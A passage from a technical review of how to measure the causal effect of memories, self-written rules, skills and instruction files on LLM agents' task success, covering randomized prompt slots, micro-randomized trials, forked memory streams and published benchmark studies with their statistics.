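A non-identification theorem follows. If retrieval never picks $m$ for a question, $U$ is zero whatever the value of $U_R$. An experiment that only adds $m$ to the store or removes it then cannot show whether $m$ is vital or useless, because the data are identical in both cases. The experiment still returns an estimate close to zero, which can be mistaken for a good reason to delete the memory.

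In one of Behnam and Wang's examples, the question is which streaming service a user started using most recently. The answer is Disney+, and a message mentioning a Disney+ free trial ranks 23rd of 458 memories. Only the top six reach the model. When the researchers deleted a random tenth of the memories before each of 90 attempts, the message never reached the model, because 17 of the 22 memories above it would have had to be deleted at once. The estimated effect and its standard error were both 0. When they instead placed the message in the prompt six times at random, the estimate was 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard error of 0.33.

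The design reserves $k$ of the prompt's $B$ slots for memories drawn at random from a pool of candidates, and retrieval fills the other $B - k$. In the main experiment, $B$ was 6, $k$ was 2, the pool had about 32 memories, and the model answered each question 90 times.

This gives 180 random placements, which the program divides evenly so that each memory gets five or six. Separate coin flips with the same average would have left about a third of the memories with fewer than five. With even division, the number of placements $n_m$ is fixed in advance, and the propensity is exactly $n_m / T$, where $T$ is the number of attempts. Weighting by these propensities reduces to a simple difference between two averages:

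$$\hat{U}_R(m) = \frac{1}{n_m}\sum_{t:\, m \in R_t} Y_t \;-\; \frac{1}{T - n_m}\sum_{t:\, m \notin R_t} Y_t$$

Its variance is $\sigma_+^2 / n_m + \sigma_-^2 / (T - n_m)$, where $\sigma_+^2$ and $\sigma_-^2$ are the variances of the outcome with and without the memory.

The estimator doesn't quite match the definition of $U_R$. When $m$ is not drawn, another random memory from the pool takes its slot, but in the definition the next-ranked memory does. The experiment therefore compares $m$ with something closer to a placebo, although the proof treats the two comparisons as the same.

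Reserved slots also can't help estimate the effect of a memory that retrieval always picks, because it is never absent from the prompt. For a question about how many babies a user's friends and relatives had, one message needed for the answer ranked third and appeared in all 90 prompts, so its effect couldn't be estimated. Randomly removing such memories provided the missing estimates but barely improved the scores.

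### What the experiments show, and their limits

Randomizing the prompt ranked memories better than randomizing the store because retrieval never picked most of the needed memories on the two conversation benchmarks (54% on the first and 67% on the second). On the first benchmark, the chance that a needed memory scored higher than an unneeded one was 0.66 with the prompt randomized and 0.54 with the store randomized. For memories that retrieval nearly always picked, the two methods worked equally well (0.655 and 0.658).

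Reserved slots can be less efficient for memories that retrieval already picks some of the time. For a question about the total hours a user had spent gaming, both methods estimated the value of a message about one game at 0.16, but the standard error was 4.5 times larger with reserved slots. Another message needed for the same total had an estimated effect of −0.26, because the model tended to output the hours from that message as the total when the other messages were missing. A rule that works only alongside another rule could look harmful in the same way.

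Applying the method to self-written rules would take many more runs. Five or six placements can be enough for a fact because one fact can determine an answer. But if a rule raises the pass rate from 60% to 65% and appears in one run in 16, as each memory did here, detecting its effect would take about 12,200 runs.

Choosing the pool is another obstacle. The researchers made sure that it contained every needed memory by using the benchmark's labels, which a developer doesn't have. The practical methods they tried found almost none of the needed memories. Using the whole store as the pool gives each memory too few random placements. With 487 memories and 90 attempts, 64% of the memories were never placed at random.

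The method also does not lead to a workable policy for deciding which memories to keep. Its estimates separated needed from unneeded memories well on the question used to make them (0.78), but poorly when averaged over about 30 questions (0.58), because most needed memories mattered for only one question. Scoring each memory by its best question had the opposite problem and led to no useful deletions.

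Behnam and Wang provide a threshold for deleting memories that could be useful for rules. A wrong deletion can't be corrected, while a memory kept by mistake can be deleted later. If a wrong deletion would affect ten times as many future questions as a wrong decision to keep, the memory should be deleted only if its estimated effect is at least 0.9 standard errors below zero. If it would affect a hundred times as many, the threshold is 1.7 standard errors below zero.

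Giving two of the six slots to random memories reduced answer quality only slightly. The average score fell by 0.026, which was not statistically significant over 30 questions. The loss came mainly from two questions that ordinary retrieval had answered well.

### Randomizing during live use

A frozen test needs tasks that the agent can attempt repeatedly from the same starting point, but in live use each task normally comes once. Mobile health researchers handle this situation with the micro-randomized trial, which randomizes the same person many times. In HeartSteps, a trial of an app that encourages walking, the app randomly decided at up to five moments a day whether to suggest some activity. The researchers then counted the steps the person took in the next 30 minutes. The app did not randomize when the person was driving.

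For an agent, each run is such a moment. When retrieval picks the test-suite rule, the program randomly includes or omits it, records the probability of including it, and later records whether the patch passed. The program does not randomize a rule that must always be present, such as one against deleting user data. A developer who believes the rule being tested helps can include it 90% of the time, but measuring its effect then requires about 8,300 eligible runs.

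If the agent keeps writing to its store during the trial, the coin flips still make the runs with and without the rule comparable at the moment of each flip. The difference in their outcomes validly estimates the rule's immediate effect for an agent that has had the rule in a random share of its earlier runs. The effect may differ for an agent that always or never had the rule, because it would have built up a different store.

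The difference between runs with and without the rule can also shrink during the trial, because an agent that fails without the rule may write it again in other words. The program would then withhold only the original. If a copy that works equally well appears in half of the runs without the original, a 5-point effect will be measured as 2.5 points. The developer can prevent this by having the program recognize copies and switch them on and off with the original.

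Standard errors also have to allow for the runs' shared history. Behnam and Wang note that their variance formula is only a lower bound when the store changes between runs.

Comparing runs within one stream misses most of the rule's effect on later learning. Suppose the agent fails a run without the test-suite rule and, as a result, writes a better rule that helps in every later run. Those later runs include or omit the test-suite rule at random, so runs with and without it improve equally, and the difference between them doesn't change. Measuring this carry-over requires comparing streams with different histories.

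## What have tests with fixed instructions found?

Researchers have run tests of this kind on instruction files for coding agents, on skills and on the memories of self-evolving agents. They found no clear effect on success in ordinary coding tasks. Skills that people had selected and checked helped a great deal on specialist tasks, while skills that models wrote before attempting a task were associated with lower scores. Few of the tests used rules that an agent had learned from its own runs, and much of the evidence about such rules is therefore indirect.

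### Instruction files in code repositories

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 438 bug fixes and feature requests. Of these, 300 came from SWE-bench Lite, an established benchmark drawn from popular Python projects that have no instruction file. The researchers built the other 138, called CTXBench, from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written an instruction file. Each agent attempted each task once with no file and once with a file that its own model had written after looking through the project. On CTXBench, each agent also attempted each task once with the developers' file. The table shows the four agents' average success rate.

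| | No file | Model-written file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | 48.8% | 48.3% | |
| CTXBench | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

None of the differences from "no file" is statistically significant. The developers' files did 4.2 points better than the model-written ones (the paper reports this as a relative difference of 7%), with p = 0.038. This difference would not be significant after correcting for the paper's four comparisons.

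The effects may still differ from zero. The p-values imply standard errors of about 2 points on CTXBench, so the data are compatible with an effect of roughly −1 to +6 points for the developers' files and −6 to +2 for the model-written ones. A five-point gain, the size we have assumed for the test-suite rule, is still possible for the developers' files but unlikely for the model-written ones.

The files changed what the agents did. With a file, agents ran more tests, read more of the project and took about three more steps per task. Model-written files raised the cost of a task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CTXBench. Gloaguen and colleagues also found that agents used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. This comparison is confounded, because the projects whose files mention uv are probably the ones that use it.

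The result closest to our test-suite rule comes from a leave-one-out test, which found that advice on testing raised cost without a detectable gain in success. Gloaguen and colleagues removed that advice from the model-written files and reran the agent that used GPT-5.2. Success rose from 54.4% to 57.7% on SWE-bench Lite (p = 0.10) and fell from 68.1% to 66.7% on CTXBench (p = 0.80). Cost fell significantly on both benchmarks, by 16% and 21% respectively.

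The main experiment estimated the exposure effect of a whole file included in every prompt. It had no placebo, so the estimate includes any effect of a longer prompt. The models also wrote their files from the project's contents, with no record of what had gone wrong in earlier runs.

### Fewer tasks, more repeats

In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) used fewer tasks and repeated each one. Claude Code attempted 15 tasks and Codex attempted 17, three times in each of three conditions, for a total of 288 graded runs.

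| | Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.5) |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 24 of 45 (53.3%) | 30 of 51 (58.8%) |
| The project's AGENTS.md in every prompt | 25 of 45 (55.6%) | 29 of 51 (56.9%) |
| Wiki pages the agent can open | 25 of 45 (55.6%) | 27 of 51 (52.9%) |

The first two rows give the exposure effect of each project's existing file. The third row is harder to interpret, because in two of the three projects the wiki was at least ten times as long as the AGENTS.md file.

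Khatri then ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out effects above a certain size. The test put any difference below 10 points for Claude Code and below 15 for Codex. Khatri rightly calls these bounds descriptive, because a simulation in the paper found that the design would detect a true 30-point effect only 57% of the time. The bounds are narrow because each agent passed or failed most tasks every time, whatever it had read. Resampling such tasks produces little variation, but it can't show what would happen on tasks that an agent passes only some of the time.

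To get more tasks of that kind, Khatri added four that Codex had passed only some of the time. Codex passed 7 of 12 runs (58%) on these tasks without instructions and 5 of 12 (42%) in each of the other conditions. Khatri also concludes that more repeats would barely help, but in the paper's simulation, increasing the runs per task from three to ten raised the chance of detecting a 15-point effect from 13% to 58%.

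Khatri's reading of four tasks that agents nearly passed is more informative. In one, the agent built the requested optimization but introduced a bug. In another, it retried after a login token had expired, although the task called for refreshing the token in advance. Khatri concludes that the agents lacked skill, and that no fact about the project would have let them pass. This plausibly explains why files of project conventions had so little effect. It applies less well to a rule about procedure, which might help an agent catch its own bug.

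One project's file did contain advice about testing, but it was the opposite of our rule, a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file in its prompt, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about a quarter sooner. Khatri found this pattern after the fact, in only five tasks, and it isn't statistically significant. Still, a rule that saves that much time could be worth keeping even if it never changes whether a patch passes.

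### Skills written before the first attempt

*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found much larger differences. Its 87 tasks call for specialist knowledge, such as estimating flood risk or analyzing hedge funds' regulatory filings. Each task comes with curated skills, which people have selected and reviewed. For three agents, the researchers also tested skills that the model wrote for itself.

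| | Claude Code (Opus 4.7) | Codex (GPT-5.5) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success without skills | 43.0% | 46.8% | 36.0% |
| Change with self-written skills, in points | −8.1 | −11.3 | −11.5 |
| Change with curated skills, in points | +18.2 | +19.7 | +24.8 |

The February 2026 version of SkillsBench reported a much smaller figure for self-written skills, a loss of 1.3 points averaged over five setups with earlier models. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) cite this figure in *SoK*, a survey of agent skills. It measures a different procedure from the current version's figure. In the February version, the agent wrote down useful knowledge and then solved the task in the same session. In the current version, the agent writes the skills in one session, where it is told not to solve the task, and then attempts the task in a fresh session with the finished skills available.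 The models and some of the tasks also differ.

In both versions, the model wrote its skills before anyone had attempted the task. It had no failed run to learn from, so what it wrote was closer to a guess about what would be useful than to a rule in our sense. The loss of 8 to 11 points is therefore the effect of writing skills before attempting the task, not the writing effect for an agent that learns from outcomes.

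Even that loss is hard to explain. Li and colleagues read a small number of runs, chosen because the scores differed sharply between conditions. In 10 of 12 runs by Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened or mentioned the self-written skills, so they can't have misled it. If this was common, much of the 11-point loss for these two agents must have come from some other difference between the conditions, which the audit doesn't identify.

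With Claude Code, the writing and solving sessions ran in the same sandbox, and on one task the writing session used up the attempt before the solving session produced anything. The runs with self-written skills also had a higher effort setting than the runs without skills.

Some self-written skills did have an effect. In one, the model wrote that a 3D scan was measured in millimeters, and the agent submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of 1,000. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the grader to accept that interpretation as well. The skill that most clearly helped contained leaked information, because the model had written it inside the environment used for grading and listed the exact parts of a web page that the grader would check.

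The gain from curated skills is a store effect, because the agent decides whether to open the available skills. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that Claude scored 55.4% on SkillsBench tasks when told to load every curated skill and 51.2% when it chose for itself.

### Do agents use the lessons they wrote?

Zhao and colleagues tested lessons that agents had drawn from earlier runs, using 13 language models and four memory systems, including ReasoningBank. They altered the raw records of the runs and the lessons separately. They emptied the records, shuffled the steps or substituted records of unrelated tasks. They also emptied the lessons, damaged some of the words, or replaced the text with irrelevant remarks (for example, that art expresses human creativity) or meaningless symbols.

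Agents depended much more on the records than on the lessons. In a system where several agents share a memory, shuffling the steps in the records of past runs cut GPT-5.2's success on household tasks from 75.4% to 47.0%. In the same system with a Qwen model, replacing the lessons with symbols lowered success only from 78.4% to 77.6%. The drop from shuffling shows that the agent reads the records, but it may overstate how much good records help, because a shuffled example can mislead an agent that would have succeeded without one.

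ReasoningBank is the most relevant case because it stores lessons but no records. Removing the lessons lowered success on all four groups of web tasks. Replacing them with irrelevant text or symbols mostly made little difference, so their content may not be what helped. The prompt's instruction to discuss the lessons at each step may also help, whatever the lessons contain.

The evidence has some weaknesses:

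- The damaged lessons were still largely readable in the paper's example, so an agent could have followed them. The tests with irrelevant text and symbols are more convincing.
- Several benchmarks had only 100 to 134 tasks. With one run per task, the standard error of a difference is 5 to 7 points, so a lesson worth five points could easily go unnoticed.
- Three of the four systems, including ReasoningBank, kept updating their memories as they worked. Their results can therefore include effects on later lessons as well as the exposure effect.

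### Lessons shown when the agent asks

An agent may also ignore a lesson because it comes at the wrong moment. In *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built ExpWeaver, which lets the agent request stored experience during a run instead of always supplying it. To test whether the requests were useful, the researchers tried one version that returned nothing when the agent asked and another that supplied experience at random steps at the same average rate. The table shows their results averaged over two memory systems and three benchmarks.

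| | Qwen3-32B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Experience shown when the agent asks | 59.0% | 68.3% |
| Agent asks and gets nothing | 54.9% | 65.7% |
| Experience shown at random steps | 53.0% | 63.5% |

The difference between the first two rows estimates the exposure effect at the moments when the agent requests help. The difference was positive in all 12 comparisons, ranging from 1.3 to 8.0 points. The paper gives no margins of error for these differences, but a pattern this consistent is unlikely to be chance. The empty reply could account for part of the difference if it confuses the agent.

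In 10 of the 12 comparisons, showing an agent experience at random steps did worse than returning nothing. Randomizing when an agent sees its lessons would therefore have been a misleading way to measure the effect of lessons it asks for.

One of the two memory systems also stores raw records. For the other, ReasoningBank, the average gain from answering the agent's requests was 3.1 points. This is compatible with the finding that ReasoningBank's lessons did no better than a placebo. In that test, the agent had the lessons from the start of every run, whether or not it needed them, and a gain of 3 points would have been hard to detect.

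### Why a change in behavior may not change success

Agents followed the AGENTS.md files and succeeded no more often. This is possible because a rule raises the success rate only if it rescues more runs than it spoils:

$$E[Y(1) - Y(0)] = P(\text{fail without, pass with}) - P(\text{pass without, fail with})$$

Suppose the test-suite rule causes the agent to run the full suite in 60% of all runs, and it would have skipped the suite in those runs without the rule. In most of them, nothing is broken and the tests only take time. In a tenth of them, the tests reveal a broken module and the agent repairs it, which adds 6 points to the success rate. In another tenth, the tests use up the steps the agent needed to finish, which subtracts 6 points. The rule therefore changes the agent's behavior in more than half of its runs but leaves its success rate the same.

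Lessons can change an agent's behavior without changing its success rate, so an unchanged rate doesn't show that the agent ignored them. Zhao and colleagues define faithful use as a change in behavior, but they mainly measure success. In one of their examples, a shopper asked how much refund to expect for a canceled order, and a stored lesson advised against opening an order's details when the total was visible. The agent cited the lesson, didn't open the details and reported the wrong amount. Without any lessons, it opened the details and answered correctly. Zhao and colleagues picked this case because the agent failed only with the lessons, so it shows that lessons can change behavior but not how often they do.

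They also used an approximate, gradient-based method to measure how strongly each part of the prompt influenced the model's output. The lessons had little influence at any layer. This result supports their view more directly than the success rates do, though they applied the method only to Qwen models in one memory system.

### Why the results differ

Curated skills contain knowledge that somebody has already checked, while a model that writes skills before its first attempt can add only what it already knows or can find in the environment. After many attempts, it can also draw on what happened in them. *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026) had one model write skills from five sets of past runs, ranging from all successes to all failures. The mix strongly affected how useful the skills were. On household tasks, failures were surprisingly informative because they revealed invalid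 actions and dead ends.

*MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) reports that skills an agent created for itself raised its score from 74.9% to 85.2%, compared with 81.2% for skills written by people. But the comparison includes only the 47 tasks that the agent's skills covered, and one skill recorded the file format that the task's grader required, so some of the gain may not carry over to new tasks.

Instructions seem to help most when they supply information the model lacks. In the February version of SkillsBench, curated skills added 51.9 points on healthcare tasks but only 4.5 on software engineering. Coding agents already have most of the information about Python that a typical instruction file could give them. In the current version, agents solved a flood-risk task only 1.9% of the time without help, because they improvised their own statistics. A skill that named the standard method raised the success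 rate to 68.5%.

When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted all other documentation from the CTXBench projects, model-written files raised success by an average of 2.7 points and did better than the developers' files. The gain could be due to chance, but it fits their explanation that model-written files mostly repeat what the agent can read elsewhere. A rule learned from a failure is less likely to already be in the documentation.

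The effect of instructions may depend on **how strong the model is**. In the ExpWeaver experiments, GPT-5.2 never requested a lesson from ReasoningBank on any of the three benchmarks in the paper's main table, so any improvement there over always seeing the lessons can't have come from reading them at better moments. Several of the strongest models in Nakayashiki's experiment likewise ignored lessons from unlucky failures. But strong models can still benefit from instructions, as curated skills added 18 to 20 points for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Of the 18 setups in SkillsBench, the one with the lowest score without skills gained the least, at 4.1 points, perhaps because it was too weak to carry out the instructions.

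### Do the rules add little, or did the tests miss the effect?

One interpretation of these results is that self-written rules add little to strong models because the model writes down what it would have done anyway. Reading the rule would then only add time and expense. The results for model-written AGENTS.md files, the placebo result for ReasoningBank and GPT-5.2's limited use of its lessons all support this interpretation.

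The other is that the tests used tasks on which the rules could not help. The coding tasks were not selected for mistakes that agents kept making and the file warned about. SkillsBench, by contrast, required contributors to supply tasks that are much easier with skills, and its curated skills produced large gains. According to Jarmak, the results of the two AGENTS.md studies could mean that the average effect is small, that gains and losses cancel out or that the tests were too weak to detect an effect.

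The choice of tasks can greatly change how many runs a test needs. Suppose a rule raises success from 60% to 80% on the one task in ten where the agent is prone to a certain mistake, and has no effect on the others. On a general benchmark with a 60% success rate, the average gain is 2 percentage points. Detecting it would take about 9,300 runs in each arm, compared with about 80 if the test used only tasks where the mistake is likely.

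The evidence better supports the first interpretation for general instruction files on ordinary coding tasks, where a large average benefit now looks unlikely. The second interpretation is at least as plausible for a narrow rule that an agent wrote after repeated failures, such as our test-suite rule. None of these studies tested such a rule on new tasks where the agent was likely to repeat the same mistake.

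## How can we measure a rule's effect on everything the agent learns afterwards?

A frozen test stops the agent from writing new rules, so it misses any effect a rule has through the rules the agent writes later. To measure this stream effect, the experimenter has to let the agent keep writing and compare whole streams. Old logs rarely help because the weights needed to reuse them become extreme over long streams.

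### Why a stream counts as one observation

Runs in the same stream share a store. A lucky pass in run 3 may leave a lesson that changes the next hundred runs, and all of those runs then carry the same piece of luck. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance between streams that comes from their having different stores, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single run's outcome within a stream. The pass rate of a stream of $T$ runs then has a variance of about

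$$\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{T}$$

A longer stream shrinks only the second term. Suppose the agent passes about 60% of its runs, $\tau$ is 3 percentage points, and each stream has 2,000 runs. The true standard error of one stream's pass rate is 3.2 points, but an analyst who treats the runs as independent will report 1.1. If that analyst compares one stream with a useless rule to one without it, the difference will look statistically significant about half the time, so the comparison needs more streams.

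*Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2024) simulated recommendations on a video platform with two groups of users, each with its own models that kept learning from that group's data. Both groups had the same algorithm, so any significant difference was a false alarm. Each experiment had more than a million users but only two separate learning processes. Standard errors that treated users as independent produced false alarms in 60% to 94% of experiments, depending on the metric, instead of the intended 5%.

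### Forking a stream

The most direct way to measure a rule's stream effect is to split a stream in two:

1. Soon after the agent writes the rule, copy the store and everything else that carries over between runs, such as the code repository, databases and user accounts.
2. Start two branches from the copy. Leave the rule in one and delete or block it in the other.
3. Give both branches the same new tasks in the same order, with writing switched on and with separate stores and environments.
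4. Grade every run with an outside grader and subtract one branch's average pass rate from the other's.
5. Repeat with new random seeds and new task orders, and treat each pair of branches as one observation.

Pairing reduces noise, as it does in a frozen test. If the two branches' pass rates have equal variance and a correlation of $\rho$ across repeats, pairing multiplies the number of streams needed by $1-\rho$. The correlation probably falls as the branches' stores become more different. Using the same random seed in both branches won't prevent this, because the same random numbers can produce different text once the prompts differ.

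Researchers can also run some pairs in which both branches keep the rule. The differences between these branches show how much two streams diverge by chance, and a consistent difference would reveal a mistake in the setup.

If every fork starts from one saved store, the result applies only to that store. This is enough for a developer deciding what to do with one agent. A claim about the rule in general requires forks from several independently grown stores, because a rule's value depends on which other rules are present.

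### When the agent writes the deleted rule again

Deleting a rule once and blocking it throughout can have opposite effects. In the earlier 200-run example, the test-suite rule adds 0.5 points by itself, but keeping it is 1 point worse than blocking it, because an agent without it finds a better method after run 50. If the developer only deletes the rule and the agent writes it again after 20 runs, the agent never finds the better method. It loses the rule's 0.5 points for a tenth of the runs, so deleting the rule is 0.05 points worse than keeping it.

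The right comparison depends on what the developer can do. A developer who can only remove a line from a notes file needs to know the effect of deleting the rule once. That analysis should include the branches in which the agent wrote the rule again. The agent tends to do this after failures, so excluding those branches would leave the luckier ones. The experimenter should also report how often and how quickly the rule returned.

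Blocking requires a program that compares each new rule with the blocked one and discards any that give the same advice. The experimenter has to decide beforehand what counts as the same advice. In our example, if the program treated the better method (running the relevant tests after every edit) as a copy of the test-suite rule, it would discard the better method, and the measured effect of keeping the rule would change from −1 to +0.5 points. The program should make the same comparison in the branch that keeps the rule, but record the matches there without discarding them.

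A rule can keep influencing an agent after the agent stops using it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a process it calls error reproduction. A faulty rule leads the agent to take faulty actions, which go into the record of the run, and the writer draws the same faulty rule from that record without having seen the original. Deleting the original rule doesn't change the record or remove any rules the writer has already drawn from it.

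To remove this influence, an experimenter can fork from a snapshot taken just before the agent wrote the rule. Alternatively, the program can log which rules were in the prompt during each run and which runs the writer used for each new rule. The experimenter can then trace the later rules that the first one influenced and delete them too, although some of them may be useful.

The direct evidence that errors in rules carry over to later rules is weak. Wang and Zhou's team labeled a rule harmful if the agent scored at least 5 points lower on test tasks where it retrieved the rule than on those where it didn't. In most of six settings, rules descended from a harmful rule were more likely to be harmful themselves. But the agent may retrieve both rules for the same hard tasks, which would make both look harmful even if neither is. The team says this association doesn't establish causation.

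### Testing copies of the store along the way

A stream's average pass rate doesn't show when a rule started to help or whether later learning undid the benefit. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tracks both with a benchmark of simulated trading tasks. Each stream has five learning episodes. Before the first episode and after each one, the program copies the store and tests the read-only copy on separate tasks.

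Comparing the agent with one that went through the same episodes without updating anything shows the effect of what the agent has written so far. Comparing it with itself when its store is switched off for the test shows how much it relies on the stored text. SkillOpt, a method that edits a skill file, beat the agent without updates by 0.76 on tasks similar to those it had learned from. But switching its skills off made almost no difference on the held-out tasks (the score was 0.03 higher without them), so it isn't clear that the skills produced the gain. A similar method, SkillBoost, gained 1.60 on similar tasks and lost 1.24 when its skills were off.

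To test forgetting, another set of streams gave the agent two episodes of one kind of task, followed by three of other kinds. A control agent that stored nothing, and so had nothing to forget, still scored worse on the second test than on the first in 23.6% of cases. Without this control, ordinary variation could have been mistaken for forgetting.

SkillOpt's score fell slightly less often, in 20.8% of cases, but its losses in the worst tenth of cases averaged 12.7, compared with 7.5 for the agent that stored nothing. A developer should therefore look at the worst streams as well as the average, although estimating losses in the worst tenth requires many streams.

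Lin and colleagues also changed the market partway through some streams, so that what the agent had learned became wrong. After correction for multiple comparisons, no method adapted significantly better than the agent without updates. The agent had only two episodes to notice the change, so it might have corrected its rules if it had been given more.

### The Salesforce re-evaluation

The largest test of whole streams covered here is an August 2026 study from Salesforce. Ye and colleagues re-evaluated Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank on three web-browser benchmarks: WebArena (812 tasks), VisualWebArena (910) and SCUBA (267), which uses customer-management software. They ran three streams in each setting. GPT-5-mini, an older model, was both the agent and the writer. The writer received the true outcome of each run instead of a model's judgment.

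On the first two benchmarks they also tried two random task orders. The table shows average success rates.

| Benchmark and task order | No memory | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, default order | 54.8% | 54.1% | 56.3% |
| WebArena, first shuffle | | 49.1% | 49.8% |
| WebArena, second shuffle | | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| VisualWebArena, default order | 54.9% | 54.5% | 55.6% |
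| VisualWebArena, first shuffle | | 52.4% | 56.0% |
| VisualWebArena, second shuffle | | 52.9% | 56.4% |
| SCUBA, default order | 29.7% | 28.0% | 31.1% |

ReasoningBank's gain of 1.5 points on WebArena in the default order was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). With three more streams per arm, the estimate was 1.4 points (p = 0.07), and the data are compatible with anything from no effect to a gain of about 3 points.

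In the shuffled orders, the gain became an average loss of 4.5 points. This loss is unlikely to be due to chance, because the spread between streams implies a standard error of only about 0.7 to 1.4 points for each shuffled order. Ye and colleagues point out that WebArena's default order starts with easier tasks, where the agent can collect good lessons before it needs them.

However, the paper reports only a single result for the agent without memory and compares every task order with it. If runs leave changes behind on the test websites, task order could affect that agent too. This is worth checking because both memory methods did worse than that agent on WebArena's GitLab tasks in the shuffled orders, even though they write and retrieve rules very differently. They passed only 45% to 47% of the tasks, compared with 53.9% for the agent without memory. Running the agent without memory in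 each shuffled order would show how much of the loss comes from memory.

The loss also didn't occur on VisualWebArena, where ReasoningBank did slightly better than no memory in all three orders. Two other models, tested on WebArena with one shuffled order, scored 3.6 points and 1.0 point lower than with no memory.

### How one lucky answer spread

Ye and colleagues read some of the stored lessons to find out why streams differed. On the map website, route directions sometimes failed to load. In one such run, the agent estimated a driving time from the straight-line distance between two coordinates, and the answer happened to be right. The writer stored the method as a reliable fallback. In streams where this lesson appeared early, the agent retrieved it more often in later runs.

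Other lessons recommended actions that the agent couldn't take, such as calling a website's programming interface or asking the user for confirmation. The writer didn't know that the agent could only use a browser.

Telling the writer about these limits, the grading criteria and any failed actions raised ReasoningBank's success rate from 49.8% to 52.7% in the first shuffled order and by 1.1 points in the second. Both results were still below the 54.8% achieved without memory, so the writer's lack of information explains only part of the loss, if memory caused the loss.

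### How many streams does a test need?

Memory seemed to make results less predictable. Across two methods and 12 groups of tasks, the standard deviation between streams was higher with memory than without it in 17 of 24 cases, and more than 50% higher in 11 of them.

With three streams per arm, any single case is weak evidence. On the GitLab tasks, the standard deviation was 3.34 points with ReasoningBank and 1.98 without memory, but a ratio at least this large would occur about a quarter of the time even if the true variation were equal. The 24 cases also aren't independent, because both methods are compared with the same 12 results without memory. With six streams per arm, ReasoningBank still varied more than the agent without memory in five of WebArena's six groups of tasks. The pattern was weaker for the other two models, appearing in 7 of 12 and 5 of 12 cases.

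These standard deviations give a rough idea of how large a test has to be. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3 points on the GitLab tasks, the number of streams per arm is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(3.34^2 + 1.98^2)}{3^2} \approx 13.1$$

or 14 after rounding up. But the reported deviations are probably too small. The best and worst ReasoningBank streams differed by 7.78 points, and the usual sample standard deviation of three numbers that far apart is at least 3.89. The paper seems to have divided by 3 instead of 2 when calculating the variance. Correcting this raises the requirement to about 20 streams per arm.

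Even the corrected figure is very uncertain. With three streams, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half to six times the estimate. The six-stream results, with standard deviations of 2.8 and 1.5, suggest about 10 streams per arm.

One pass through WebArena cost about $25 with GPT-5-mini, so running 40 streams of the 180 GitLab tasks would cost roughly $220, plus the cost of writing and reading the memories. A stronger model would cost more.

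These figures are for switching a whole memory system on or off, and a single rule is likely to have a smaller effect. Detecting the 1-point effect in our example would take nine times as many streams, or about 120 per arm even with the uncorrected deviations. That is more than 21,000 runs per arm, though pairing would reduce the number. Developers will usually have to limit such tests to rules that could matter a lot, or to groups of rules.

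### Storing rules or throwing them away

Wang and colleagues tested whether agents should store rules at all. Their agents did ten rounds of 50 tasks, and after each round the researchers froze the memory and tested it on separate tasks. The tasks were simulated household chores, online shopping and science experiments. Averaged over three models and these three benchmarks, agents that stored only records of past runs succeeded 53.5% of the time, and those that also stored rules succeeded 49.3% of the time.

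Adding rules caused an average loss of 4.2 points, but the effect varied widely by model. Llama-4-Scout lost 10.4 points and Qwen3-Coder-Next lost 4.6, while Gemma 4 gained 2.4. Rules and records shared limited space in the prompt, so part of the loss may come from the agent seeing fewer records.

The researchers' own system, Anti-Persistence, often writes guidance for the current task from past records and deletes it after the run. The system had the highest average success rate, at 59.9%. To test whether deleting the guidance helped, they compared the system with a version that stored the guidance for later tasks.

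| Model and tasks | Guidance deleted after use | Guidance stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Each figure is an average over three streams. The differences are large compared with the spread between streams, especially for Llama-4-Scout. They support the claim that storing guidance hurt these agents, but they don't show that it impaired later learning. The agents with stored guidance could still read it during the final test, so bad advice in the prompt could account for the whole loss. Switching the stored guidance off for that test, as Lin and colleagues do, would help separate the two explanations.

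### When both arms write to one store

When a developer randomizes a rule run by run in live use, runs with the rule and runs without it save lessons to the same store. Lessons from each group then reach the other and contaminate it.

Companies have the same problem when they test recommendation algorithms that learn from shared data. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) describes a field experiment in which a platform showed some users recently published content more often. Users in the control group also began to see and consume more of it, although their algorithm hadn't changed. The platform had randomized whole countries, so influence between friends is an unlikely explanation.

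These companies usually want the global treatment effect, which is the difference between giving everyone the new algorithm from the start and giving it to no one. The equivalent for an agent is the stream effect. Si tested four ways of estimating the global treatment effect in simulated experiments that changed how a platform ranks short and long videos. The table shows each method's errors in estimating the effect on the share of short videos, over 100 simulated experiments.

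| Training data | Counterpart for an agent | Average error, in points | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by both groups | One store for both arms | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| None, because the models are frozen | Frozen test | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Separate for each group | Separate stores | −0.3 | 1.5 |
| Shared but weighted | Each run counts more in one store than in the other | 0.2 | 0.4 |

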